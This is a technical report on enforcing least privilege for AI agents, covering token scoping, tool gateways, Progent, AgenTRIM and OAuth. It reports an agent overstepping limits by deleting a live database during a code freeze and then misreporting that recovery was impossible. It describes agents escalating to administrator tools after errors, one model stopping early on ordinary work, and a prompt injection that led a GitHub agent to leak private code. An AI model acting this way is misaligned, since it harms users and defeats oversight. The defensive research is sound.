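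Parkinson and colleagues describe what happens when nobody makes the list for a coding agent. The agent connects to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository. Issues are reports and requests, and strangers can write them in a public repository.

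The task needs two read-only tools in one repository. The quickest way to connect the agent is a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope, but that token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and is valid for all of the user's repositories, including private ones.

An attacker can exploit the difference. Parkinson and colleagues summarise one such attack, which the security firm Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. A malicious instruction in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attacker didn't have to steal the token or defeat any check, because the token allowed every request the agent made.

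GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which the user can restrict to chosen repositories and kinds of access. A fine-grained token with read access to that one repository would have stopped the attack:

| | Classic token, "repo" scope | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Every one the user can access | The one to summarise |
| Kind of access | Reading and writing | Reading |
| Agent follows the instruction to collect private code | GitHub supplies it | GitHub refuses |
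| Agent follows the instruction to publish | GitHub accepts the text | GitHub refuses |

Restricting the token to one repository provides most of the protection. If the token had been read-only but valid for every repository, the agent could still have read the private code and might have sent it out through another tool, such as a web browser. With the narrow token, the agent has no private code to send, although the injected instruction may still spoil the summary.

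The narrow token doesn't cover the user's next task. Fixing a failing build requires permission to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. If the baseline included all of this access, the agent would hold write access every time it read a stranger's issue, so write access should be granted for the repair instead. Parkinson and colleagues continue the example with temporary permissions. The grant should also be narrow. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives the example that an agent fixing a failing test should not also receive write access to the pipeline, the automated process that builds and releases the software.

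### How common surplus permissions are

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures on surplus permissions, both from before AI agents were widespread. A study at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium examined 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically when something happens in a repository) and found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. In 2023, Microsoft reported that the identities it analyzed across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions.

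Microsoft published its figure in a blog post announcing new features of its identity product, so it had a commercial reason to present the problem as large. The 99.8 percent includes every workflow with even one surplus permission, while the 1 percent is the share of granted permissions that people and programs used. An administrator cannot tell from either number how many permissions to remove, because someone may need a permission only once a year, for example to restore a backup.

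*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It identified 6,590 of them, a little under 10 percent, as over-privileged, meaning that they included actions beyond the user's current task. The count depends on that definition and on an automated detector that makes some mistakes, so it doesn't show that surplus permissions have become rarer since 2022.

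### Dangerous combinations

The fourth step is needed because permissions that are each justified can be dangerous in combination. The best-known test for this is the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted text, access sensitive data, and change something or communicate with the outside. A few months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had called a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

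Applied to the GitHub agent, with a public repository, the rule gives these results:

| What the agent may do | Untrusted text | Sensitive data | Change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issues | yes | no | no |
| Read the public issues and write public code | yes | no | yes |
| Read the public issues and private code | yes | yes | no |
| Use everything the classic token allows | yes | yes | yes |

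The two middle rows both pass. But if one approver adds public writing on Monday and another adds private reading on Tuesday, the agent ends up with all three properties, even though each change was reasonable on its own. Someone has to check the full list of permissions each time it changes. The check also has to cover the whole session, because private code the agent has read stays in its working text after the permission ends.

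*AgentCap* (2026) builds such checks into the policy. Its rules prevent an agent from holding two permissions that are hazardous together, and require it to take certain information-gathering steps before a write.

Passing the Rule of Two doesn't make a baseline safe. An agent with the permissions in the second row can't leak private code, but an injected instruction could make it add a harmful change to public software that other people install. The rule also depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as having no outside connection when it does, the agent can hold the forbidden combination without any warning. Some legitimate work needs all three properties, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one. Parkinson and colleagues would require the owner's approval for each such use, or a trusted step that cleans the material before a separate session publishes it.

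Read-only access still needs this analysis, though people sometimes skip it. An agent with only read access to a file cannot change or delete it, but the file may contain a password that opens something else. A tool that only fetches web pages can still send private text to whoever runs a website, by including the text in the address it requests. Even a narrow read permission can reveal more than intended. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an agent that may see only this week's calendar. If an event is labeled "weekly", the agent also learns something about next week.

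### Writing the list by hand or from logs

Writing the list by hand works best when the person knows the job and the system has precise enough permissions to express it. AC4A provides such permissions. Each one pairs a resource with an action, and resources form a tree, so that a calendar divides into years, months and days. A user can let an agent read the events of 15 October 2026 and nothing else, or create new events without changing existing ones. When the agent makes a call, the system works out which permissions the call needs and refuses it unless the user's grants cover all of them. AC4A does not choose the permissions, so its restrictions are only as precise as the user's list. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system with case studies instead of error rates.

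Professionals also write permission lists that are too long. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied connectors, the ready-made links between an AI assistant and services such as Gmail, and compared the operations each connector's permissions allowed with those its advertised functions required. Six of the nine connectors they list had excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permissions for 50 operations when permissions for 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connector had 12 instead of 5. Both could modify or delete items, although the product advertised only reading. Claude's connectors for the same two services had no excess permissions, but its Google Drive connector had an optional permission to change and delete files. The companies may have corrected these lists since.

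A policy's author can work from usage logs instead of memory. AWS advises teams to start an agent's role with no permissions, and sells a service that drafts a policy from logged actions. The guidance gives no error rates. A new agent has no logs, so the team has to run it in a test environment first or use the logs of a similar agent. Either way, the drafted policy will omit permissions for anything the agent didn't do in that period, such as preparing the year-end accounts. It may also allow too much, because the log records everything the agent did, including what it didn't need to do. For example, if an agent searched the whole mailbox to find one invoice, the policy will let it do so again.

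### Deriving the list from the task

MiniScope calculates the list from the agent's plan. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user sets a task, the agent submits the calls it intends to make, and a separate program finds the smallest set of scopes that allows them all. These are scopes in OAuth, the standard through which many online services issue access tokens. The calculation is an optimisation problem:

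minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and every call in the plan must have at least one chosen scope that allows it. Zhu and colleagues base a scope's weight on how many operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately is simpler but can miss the best combination, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. The user then approves or refuses any chosen scopes the agent doesn't already have.

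*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither broader than the other. For example, an agent might find a customer's telephone number in either the address book or the mailbox. You can't tell which is more private by counting operations, so somebody has to decide that before the program can choose well.

MiniScope is also limited by how broad scopes are. A scope that lets an agent message one colleague on Slack typically lets it message anyone in the workspace. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAuth, a system that authorises the particular action instead of the type of action. Each service receives the user's task and has its own language model translate it into a short program. Ordinary code then derives the exact calls the service should expect. Services sign the values they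 return, so the agent can't alter them on the way to another service.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi account's balance from a Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase will accept a payment of $100 to Citi. It will stop a payment of $101, or one to anybody else, and ask the user. No scope written in advance could have specified that amount, because nobody knew it until Citi replied.

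Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from those tasks, for instance by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run as originally worded and interrupted the user in the other 29. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without interruption.

The perfect score is less impressive because of the rewriting. In one original task, the agent had to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", finding the details in someone's message. The new version gives her name, her email address and the two channels, which the user had wanted the agent to find. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent could fill in such details before submitting the task. But the details would then come from text that an attacker might have written, and the design relies on the user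 to review every task carefully. The design also requires services to adopt the system, and the researchers acknowledge that their benchmark tasks were favourable.

### Asking a model to write the list

A language model can draft a list in seconds for a task nobody has seen before. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* They gave models 120 realistic tasks for a computer's command line and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct answers, and the researchers also tested whether the agent could finish the work and whether attacks succeeded under each policy. (Their benchmark is called AuthBench, as is the unrelated one that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth.)

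The models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. An instruction to be stricter or more generous might have helped if they had erred in only one direction. Giving them more time to reason didn't fix the problem. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, so some produced overly broad lists of permissions and others produced lists too narrow for the task.

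Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model choose permissions in two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists every permission it might need, then reviews each one and removes those it can't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8 percent for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model.

Zhu and colleagues tested models on a narrower version of the problem, in which the model already has the plan and only has to choose the scopes. Commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and openly available ones in 20 to 34 percent. The requests were synthetic, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if it granted more than MiniScope's or too little for the task, so MiniScope couldn't score lower than the models. Later models still tend to grant too much. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege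 Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites the FORTIS benchmark, in which ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege.

| How the list is made | Errors that make it too broad | Errors that make it too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, for commercial connectors (Zhu and colleagues) | 6 of 9 asked for surplus permissions | Not measured |
| From usage logs (AWS) | No published rate | No published rate |
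| From the agent's plan, by MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues) | Not tested independently | Not tested independently |
| From the task's wording, by PAuth (Sharma and colleagues) | 0 of 634 off-task calls allowed | 29 of 100 tasks interrupted, or none after rewriting |
| A model chooses scopes for a plan (Zhu and colleagues) | On average, GPT-5 allowed 3 to 12 percent more operations than MiniScope, and Qwen 3 allowed 28 to 119 percent more | Rare for commercial models except with Outlook |
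| A model writes a file policy (Yan and colleagues) | Often grants unused or sensitive access | Often omits needed access |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The gaps in the last column also make some methods look better than they are, because a method can look secure simply by refusing many requests. Surapani and colleagues argue for measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

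A further risk of letting a model write its own list is that an attacker's text can influence which permissions it requests if the model reads that text first. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system called CapScope that asks for the list before the model has seen any text from the repository or any output from a tool. Ordinary software then checks the list and turns it into a limit for the whole task. An instruction injected into the repository arrives too late to change that limit, but the model has to predict which permissions it needs without seeing the files.

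An agent can complete its task with narrow permissions. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent divided work on a dispute over a satellite-mapped boundary among several assistants. An ordinary model gave the assistant analyzing images a whole folder and three tools for searching and reading it. A model trained for the purpose gave that assistant two images, one data file and a single reading tool. The task succeeded in all five runs with the narrower permissions and in four of five with the broader ones. These are too few runs to show that narrower permissions improve results.

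*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict settings modelled on those that companies commonly use, and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. Although the evidence comes from only one set of 89 tasks, it is a good reason to test the starting permissions again when a supplier replaces the model, since permissions that are sufficient for one model may be too restrictive for another.

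For an agent with one recurring job, a short list of permissions written by hand is usually best, because someone who knows the job can read all of it. If the tasks vary, a small set of standing permissions makes more sense, with others worked out for each task. Systems such as Progent and AgenTRIM can enforce permissions that narrow as the agent works. In either case, having a model draft the permissions can save time, provided that someone other than the model checks them.

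The team should then test the list on the first tasks, using harmless data. If the agent is refused an action, the team should find out why it tried that action before adding a permission, since it may have had no reason to. The team can find unneeded permissions with the method that worked for home devices, which is to remove one permission, run the tasks again, and leave it out if everything still works and no rarer task needs it.

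## Enforcing the limits from outside

A list of permissions has no effect unless something blocks the actions that aren't on it. The simplest approach would be to show the agent the list, or just tell it to use no more power than it needs, and rely on it to comply. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well agents restrain themselves.

### Do agents pick the least powerful tool that works?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPrivBench, the test of 11 agents mentioned above. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more power than the task needs, such as administrator access or a way around an approval step. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary tools are the adviser's form, the registrar's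 system and the course software. The more powerful ones let the agent use an administrator's override, write directly to the database or edit a file on the server.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools succeed at once, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues measure how often an agent uses a powerful tool too early:

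over-privilege rate = scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried ÷ all scenarios

This measure is lenient. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses the administrator's override doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked.

Even so, six of the models exceeded 30 percent, and the rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In the enrolment scenario, a small model tried the adviser's form, got an error message with an instruction to retry, and used the administrator's override instead.

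General safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but raised its over-privilege rate from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The requests in ToolPrivBench are all legitimate, so an agent trained to refuse harmful ones has nothing to refuse. Training aimed directly at the choice of tools worked much better, though Qwen3-8B still chose tools with more privilege than it needed in 27 percent of the scenarios.

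### Does it help to label the powerful tools?

An agent might choose badly because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* In October they ran the ToolPrivBench scenarios 27,456 times in total across eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, but the agent could ignore the note.

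They compared five conditions. In two of them the agent also received an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level. The labels made the largest difference, in percentage points, to Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without a powerful tool |
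|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Privilege labels alone cut premature use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time did not significantly reduce premature use on any of the eight models and significantly increased it on two. The improvement therefore came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

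With labels alone, the agent still used a powerful tool in 73 percent of the scenarios. A scenario about publishing an article shows why. Without labels, the agent tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got errors from all three and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

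The rise in safe completion from 18.8 to 51.1 percent was the largest in the experiment, though GPT-5.2 reached a higher rate, 68.9 percent, with the instruction alone. Five of the eight models completed less than a third of their tasks without a powerful tool, whatever the condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of premature escalation, but with nothing added it completed only about 20 percent of its tasks, with or without a powerful tool. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the user to do the work.

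The cost labels also need protection from tampering. In a smaller test on two models, Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the costs with random numbers, and most of the benefit remained. Imperfect labels can therefore still help an owner, but a model may also follow a wrong label, so someone who can edit the tool descriptions could disguise a dangerous tool by giving it a low cost.

Both experiments used simulated tools and scripted errors, which were more frequent than most real services produce. When every tool worked the first time, two of the models in the second experiment used a powerful tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 percent of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft their labels. Newer models may well show more restraint.

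But neither experiment included an attacker. An owner may tolerate an agent that accidentally overreaches in one task out of a hundred, but an attacker can keep looking for text that makes the agent overreach. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same argument about any check that depends on a model. If the model correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent, and nobody can prove that the model will always follow the policy. They recommend using deterministic information from outside the model, meaning information that doesn't depend on how the model responds.

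### An instruction and a limit: the Replit database

An incident in July 2025 shows the difference between telling an agent not to do something and preventing it. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

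Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and the model chose its next action based on the whole conversation. The database had no information about the freeze. When it received a command with a valid credential that allowed deletion, it ran the command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. This separation is an enforced limit. If the agent's credential works only on a development copy, the same mistaken command deletes only that copy, which the owner can replace. The protection doesn't depend on why the agent ran the command, which nobody outside the company could establish with certainty. A filter for prompt injections wouldn't have helped, because no attacker was involved.

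Instructions are still useful. In the labelling experiment, the instruction led most of the models to finish more tasks without a powerful tool, and an agent that seldom attempts forbidden actions seldom gets stuck on a refusal. But the owner should set the limits assuming that the agent will at some point ignore every instruction.

### One tool call, from the agent to the service

An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, so the natural place for a check is between the call and its effect. Surapani and colleagues point out that the model that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A check has to combine information from all of them.

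Take the agent that summarises GitHub issues, and suppose it wants to read issue 12. In a careful design, the call takes the following path:

1. The model writes a call that consists of a tool name, "read issue", and arguments that give the repository and the issue number. At this point the call is only text.
2. The software that runs the agent passes the call to a *tool gateway*, a program between the agent and its tools. It also passes on the identities of the agent and the user.
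3. The gateway compares the call with the policy. The policy allows this tool for this repository, so the call continues. If the call had named a private repository, the gateway would have returned an error and GitHub would never have received a request.
4. The gateway obtains an access token from a *credential broker*, a program that stores credentials and releases them for permitted uses. The gateway attaches the token to the request.
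5. GitHub checks the token's scope and returns the issue.
6. The gateway receives the reply, removes anything the task doesn't need, and passes the rest to the model.

Even if the issue contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the next call has to pass through the same steps, and the injected text can't change the policy in step 3 or the token's scope in step 5. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* likewise calls for checking every tool call against a written policy before the call runs, with the agent's identity and the original user's context passed along.

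The model never handles the token in this design, and much of the protection depends on that. If the token is in a settings file on the agent's machine, an agent that can run commands can read it and contact GitHub directly. The gateway then checks only the calls the agent chooses to send through it.

The token is also often kept in the tool server, the program that turns a tool call into a request the service understands. This is better than keeping it among the agent's own files, but any program that can reach the tool server may be able to use the token. If the server runs on the same machine and under the same account as the agent, the agent may be able to read the token too. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machine that hosts them.

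A broker keeps the token out of both places, but it is another program for the organisation to maintain, and an intruder who takes it over gains every credential it holds. The router should also block direct connections from the agent's machine to GitHub, so that the agent can reach GitHub only through the gateway.

### What each kind of enforcement point can check

The gateway is one of several places to put a check. Each has access to different information, which determines the rules it can enforce.

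| Enforcement point | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation: a router or firewall that divides the network into zones | The addresses, ports and amount of traffic | The choice of action within an allowed service, because the traffic is usually encrypted, and anything that happens on the agent's own machine |
| Sandbox: restrictions that the operating system places on the agent's programs | The files, programs and network connections they try to open | The meaning of a request to an allowed service |
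| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments, the identities behind the call, and the reply | Actions that don't go through the gateway, and whatever the tool does after it accepts a call |
| Credential broker | Which agent wants which credential, and for which service | Actions that need no credential, and later uses of a token that the broker has handed over |

For the security camera, segmentation is often enough. The camera uses the recording service for one purpose, so restricting where it may connect largely restricts what it may do. An agent's connection to GitHub reveals much less about what the agent is doing, because the router handles encrypted traffic to the same address whether the agent is reading an issue or deleting a repository.

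Suppose the GitHub agent works on a laptop and has access to private code, and an attacker injects an instruction to delete the user's photos, post the code in a public comment, and send it to the attacker's website. A sandbox can prevent the deletion by keeping the agent's programs out of the photo folder. Segmentation or a sandbox with network rules can block the connection to the attacker's website. Neither prevents the public comment if GitHub is an allowed destination. The gateway can block the comment if the agent posts it through a tool that the gateway controls. The broker can supply a read-only token, in which case GitHub will reject the comment.

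No single check stops all three actions, so the choice depends on what the agent can do. If it can only call a few online services, a gateway and narrow tokens cover most of the risk. An agent that runs commands or its own code also needs a sandbox, because its programs can open files and connections without making a tool call. A small team can probably start with the sandbox and narrow tokens, because the operating system and the online service already enforce them, whereas somebody has to write and maintain a gateway's rules for every tool.

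Agents that operate a web browser are hard to restrict because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen doesn't identify what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website. These requests specify the action in a form that a rule can describe, whatever the agent clicked. The website's developers have to supply information about what the requests mean, which limits how quickly such a system can be adopted.

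### Progent: narrowing automatically, widening with approval

Even a perfectly reliable enforcement point can apply the wrong policy. An agent's needs change as it works, so a policy that fits the first step may be too narrow or too broad for later ones. A person or program has to update the policy, often after the agent has read text from untrusted sources.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy made up of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages, but only to a particular person. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and refuses any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text has arrived. It can later propose changes, and Progent handles those that narrow the policy differently from those that broaden it.

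In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that one email | This becomes the first policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading recent mail, looking up the Slack account and posting on Slack | The change widens the policy, so it needs approval |
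| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow posts only to "alice" | The change narrows the policy, so it applies at once |
| One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending email, if the injection has fooled the model | The change widens the policy, so an approver can refuse it |

The distinction has an exact definition. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

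A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one fails this test and needs approval. Progent checks the condition with a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula holds in every case. Because the solver compares the rules themselves, clever wording in an email can't affect its answer. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

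The solver can't determine whether widening the policy is a good idea. In the example, the useful request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both come from the text of an email, and both would widen the policy. Progent makes sure that such requests reach an approver, but the approver still has to judge them correctly.

#### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 percent without a defence to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate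 ones.

In these tests, Progent approved every widening automatically, to represent a careless user. An approver who always agrees provides no confinement, so the results don't test monotonic confinement. They mostly show the value of a narrow policy, even one written by a model. Without any updates, the first policy cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed this review, although a busy user might be less careful than the reviewers in an experiment.

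Progent also helped agents whose models already resisted attacks. Attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. This is evidence that better models and outside checks work well together, at least for models from 2025.

The effect on legitimate work is less certain. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. AgenTRIM, a January 2026 paper on a competing system, describes a clear loss of completed tasks under Progent, based on Progent's own published results. Shi and colleagues revised their paper that May, so the two descriptions may refer to different versions.

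An outside review in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026), published before the revision, raised two further objections. The first is that the guarantees are only as good as the policies, which people find hard to write correctly. The second is that hostile text in a tool's reply might lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The current design partly answers the second objection, since a looser policy can't take effect silently. The first still applies, because a policy that starts too broad can stay that way without ever needing an approval.

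Shi and colleagues also list attacks that Progent doesn't address. An attacker can persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product over another when the policy allows both purchases. The attacker can also make the agent give its user false information, since a written answer isn't a tool call.

### AgenTRIM: a different set of tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools are available to an agent at each step. Before the agent goes into use, AgenTRIM searches the agent's code for tools, runs them in a controlled environment to find out what they do, and rewrites their descriptions to match, because a tool's own description can be careless or deliberately misleading. Across 500 test configurations, the process missed 0.3 percent of the tools and reported none that didn't exist.

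AgenTRIM then sorts the tools by risk. By default, a tool that only reads is low-risk, and one that makes lasting changes outside the agent is high-risk. While the agent works, it proposes one or more calls at each step, and a fixed rule decides which tools to make available:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, all the low-risk tools are available.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, just those tools are available.
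- If it proposes a mixture, only the low-risk tools are available, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A second language model, the judge, then decides whether each high-risk call fits the task. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction can't use that reasoning to persuade the judge.

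The filter provides less protection than it appears to. If an injection leads a banking agent to propose a single payment to an attacker, the rule makes the payment tool available because the agent proposed it, and only the judge can then block the payment. The judge is itself a model, and its summary is based partly on the results of earlier calls, which may include the attacker's text. Progent's solver doesn't have this weakness, but what it checks is narrower.

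The default risk labels also leave every reading tool available for much of the agent's work. These include tools that fetch web pages, and such tools can leak private text through the addresses they request. AgenTRIM lets owners label these tools high-risk, and an owner whose agent handles private data should do so.

On AgentDojo, Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks with AgenTRIM than with any of the benchmark's four built-in defences. They claim that AgenTRIM also keeps the rate of successful attacks low and lets agents complete more tasks when compared with Progent and three other recent systems. They also found that agents completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it, whether or not they were under attack. This may be because AgenTRIM breaks the work into short steps and keeps track of progress, which could help an agent regardless of security. If so, the gain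 doesn't show that restricting tools has no downside.

The comparison with Progent and the other recent systems calls for some caution, because Betser and colleagues took those systems' results from their original papers, and starting conditions differ between papers. For example, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) analyses AgentDojo runs in which 300 of 629 attacks, or 47.7 percent, succeeded against an undefended agent. Shi and colleagues started from 39.9 percent, although both papers used a version of GPT-4o. If undefended agents can differ by almost eight points, a difference of one or two points between defences in separate papers means little. Large reductions within a single paper are much better evidence.

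Progent's approach is the better model for most organisations, because ordinary software makes the final check and a person can read the rules. AgenTRIM's inventory of tools is worth adopting alongside it, because nobody can write sound rules for a tool whose description is wrong.

### Signs of a gap

The most common gap is probably a misplaced credential. A team installs a gateway but leaves the old access token in the tool server or a settings file because removing it might break something. Everything appears to work, and the gateway's log looks normal. An administrator can test for this from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's permissions. If the administrator finds a usable token in the files or settings, or can connect directly to the service, the agent can bypass the gateway.

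The same problem can also show up in the service's own log. Every action that GitHub records for the agent should have a matching entry in the gateway's log. An action with no matching entry bypassed the gateway, perhaps through a forgotten second token.

Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program that relays the agent's traffic, which protects an existing agent without changes to its code. But Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy doesn't cover built-in tools that don't use an outside connection. Covering those requires adding Progent to the agent's code. A team should therefore list every tool the agent has, use each one once, and confirm that the enforcement point recorded it.

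A log with no refusals may mean that the agent never attempted anything forbidden, or that the policy allows everything. To find out which, operators can attempt a forbidden action with harmless data after each change to the policy or the agent.

Checks on individual calls can also miss harm that builds up over many of them. A support agent may be allowed to look up any one customer's record, and a gateway that checks each call separately will let it look up every customer's record. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in this area. A cap on the number of records per task helps, but a patient attacker can spread the requests over many tasks.

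A refusal can lead an agent to look for another route. In ToolPrivBench, agents switched to more powerful tools after temporary errors, and they may well do the same after a refusal. Progent's standard refusal message even encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments so that it can finish legitimate work. Administrators who review the log should therefore check what the agent did just after each refusal. If it reached the same result with a different tool, the policy left a way around the restriction.

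## Granting more: who may approve and what must be checked

Sooner or later, the limits block necessary work. For example, when the GitHub agent's user asks it to repair a failing build, someone has to decide whether to grant it permission to change code.

A careful system handles the request in six steps:

1. The software that runs the agent states which permission is missing and for which resource. Here it is permission to write code in one repository.
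2. The software attaches the task, "repair the failing build". Without it, an approver can't tell that a request to change the release pipeline goes too far.
3. The system sends the request to an approver, chosen by rules that the agent can't edit.
4. The approver checks that the permission fits the task. The system checks that this approver may give the permission, and that the addition wouldn't break the agent's ceiling.
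5. If the request passes, the system issues a credential with the added permission and an end time.
6. The system logs the request, the task, the approver, the answer and the credential. It logs refusals too, because a run of refused requests may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

The log should let someone trace each later action back to the grant. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of what prompted it. They want a person to be able to contest an action afterwards, which is hard if the log records only a token's name.

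### Asking for permissions as the work needs them

OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, divides the work among three programs. The *client*, in this case the software that runs the agent, requests access by naming scopes. The *authorization server* asks the user for consent, usually on a page that lists those scopes, and issues the token. The *resource server*, which holds the data, later checks whether the token carries the scope each call needs.

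*OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2019) argues that requesting every scope a client might ever need on the first day gives the client too much access and makes consent worse for the user. Under *incremental authorization*, the client asks for each scope when it first needs it. The user has just requested the work that requires the scope, and so has some idea why the client is asking.

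*OAuth 2.0 Incremental Auth* (Denniss, 2018), an earlier draft, defined a setting that tells the authorization server to include the client's previous grants in the new one. It advised against automatically approving such requests from public clients, which are programs such as phone apps that can't keep a credential secret. Another program could pose as the app and collect everything the user had granted the app. The draft expired before it became a standard, but newer protocols use the same idea.

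Unlike incremental authorization, which adds permissions, *step-up authentication* gives the service stronger evidence of the user's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9470, defines a standard way to request it. In one of its examples, an online shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain value. The client's token may already allow purchases, but the shop can refuse an expensive one with the error "insufficient_user_authentication". The refusal can list the accepted login methods and the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last logged in.

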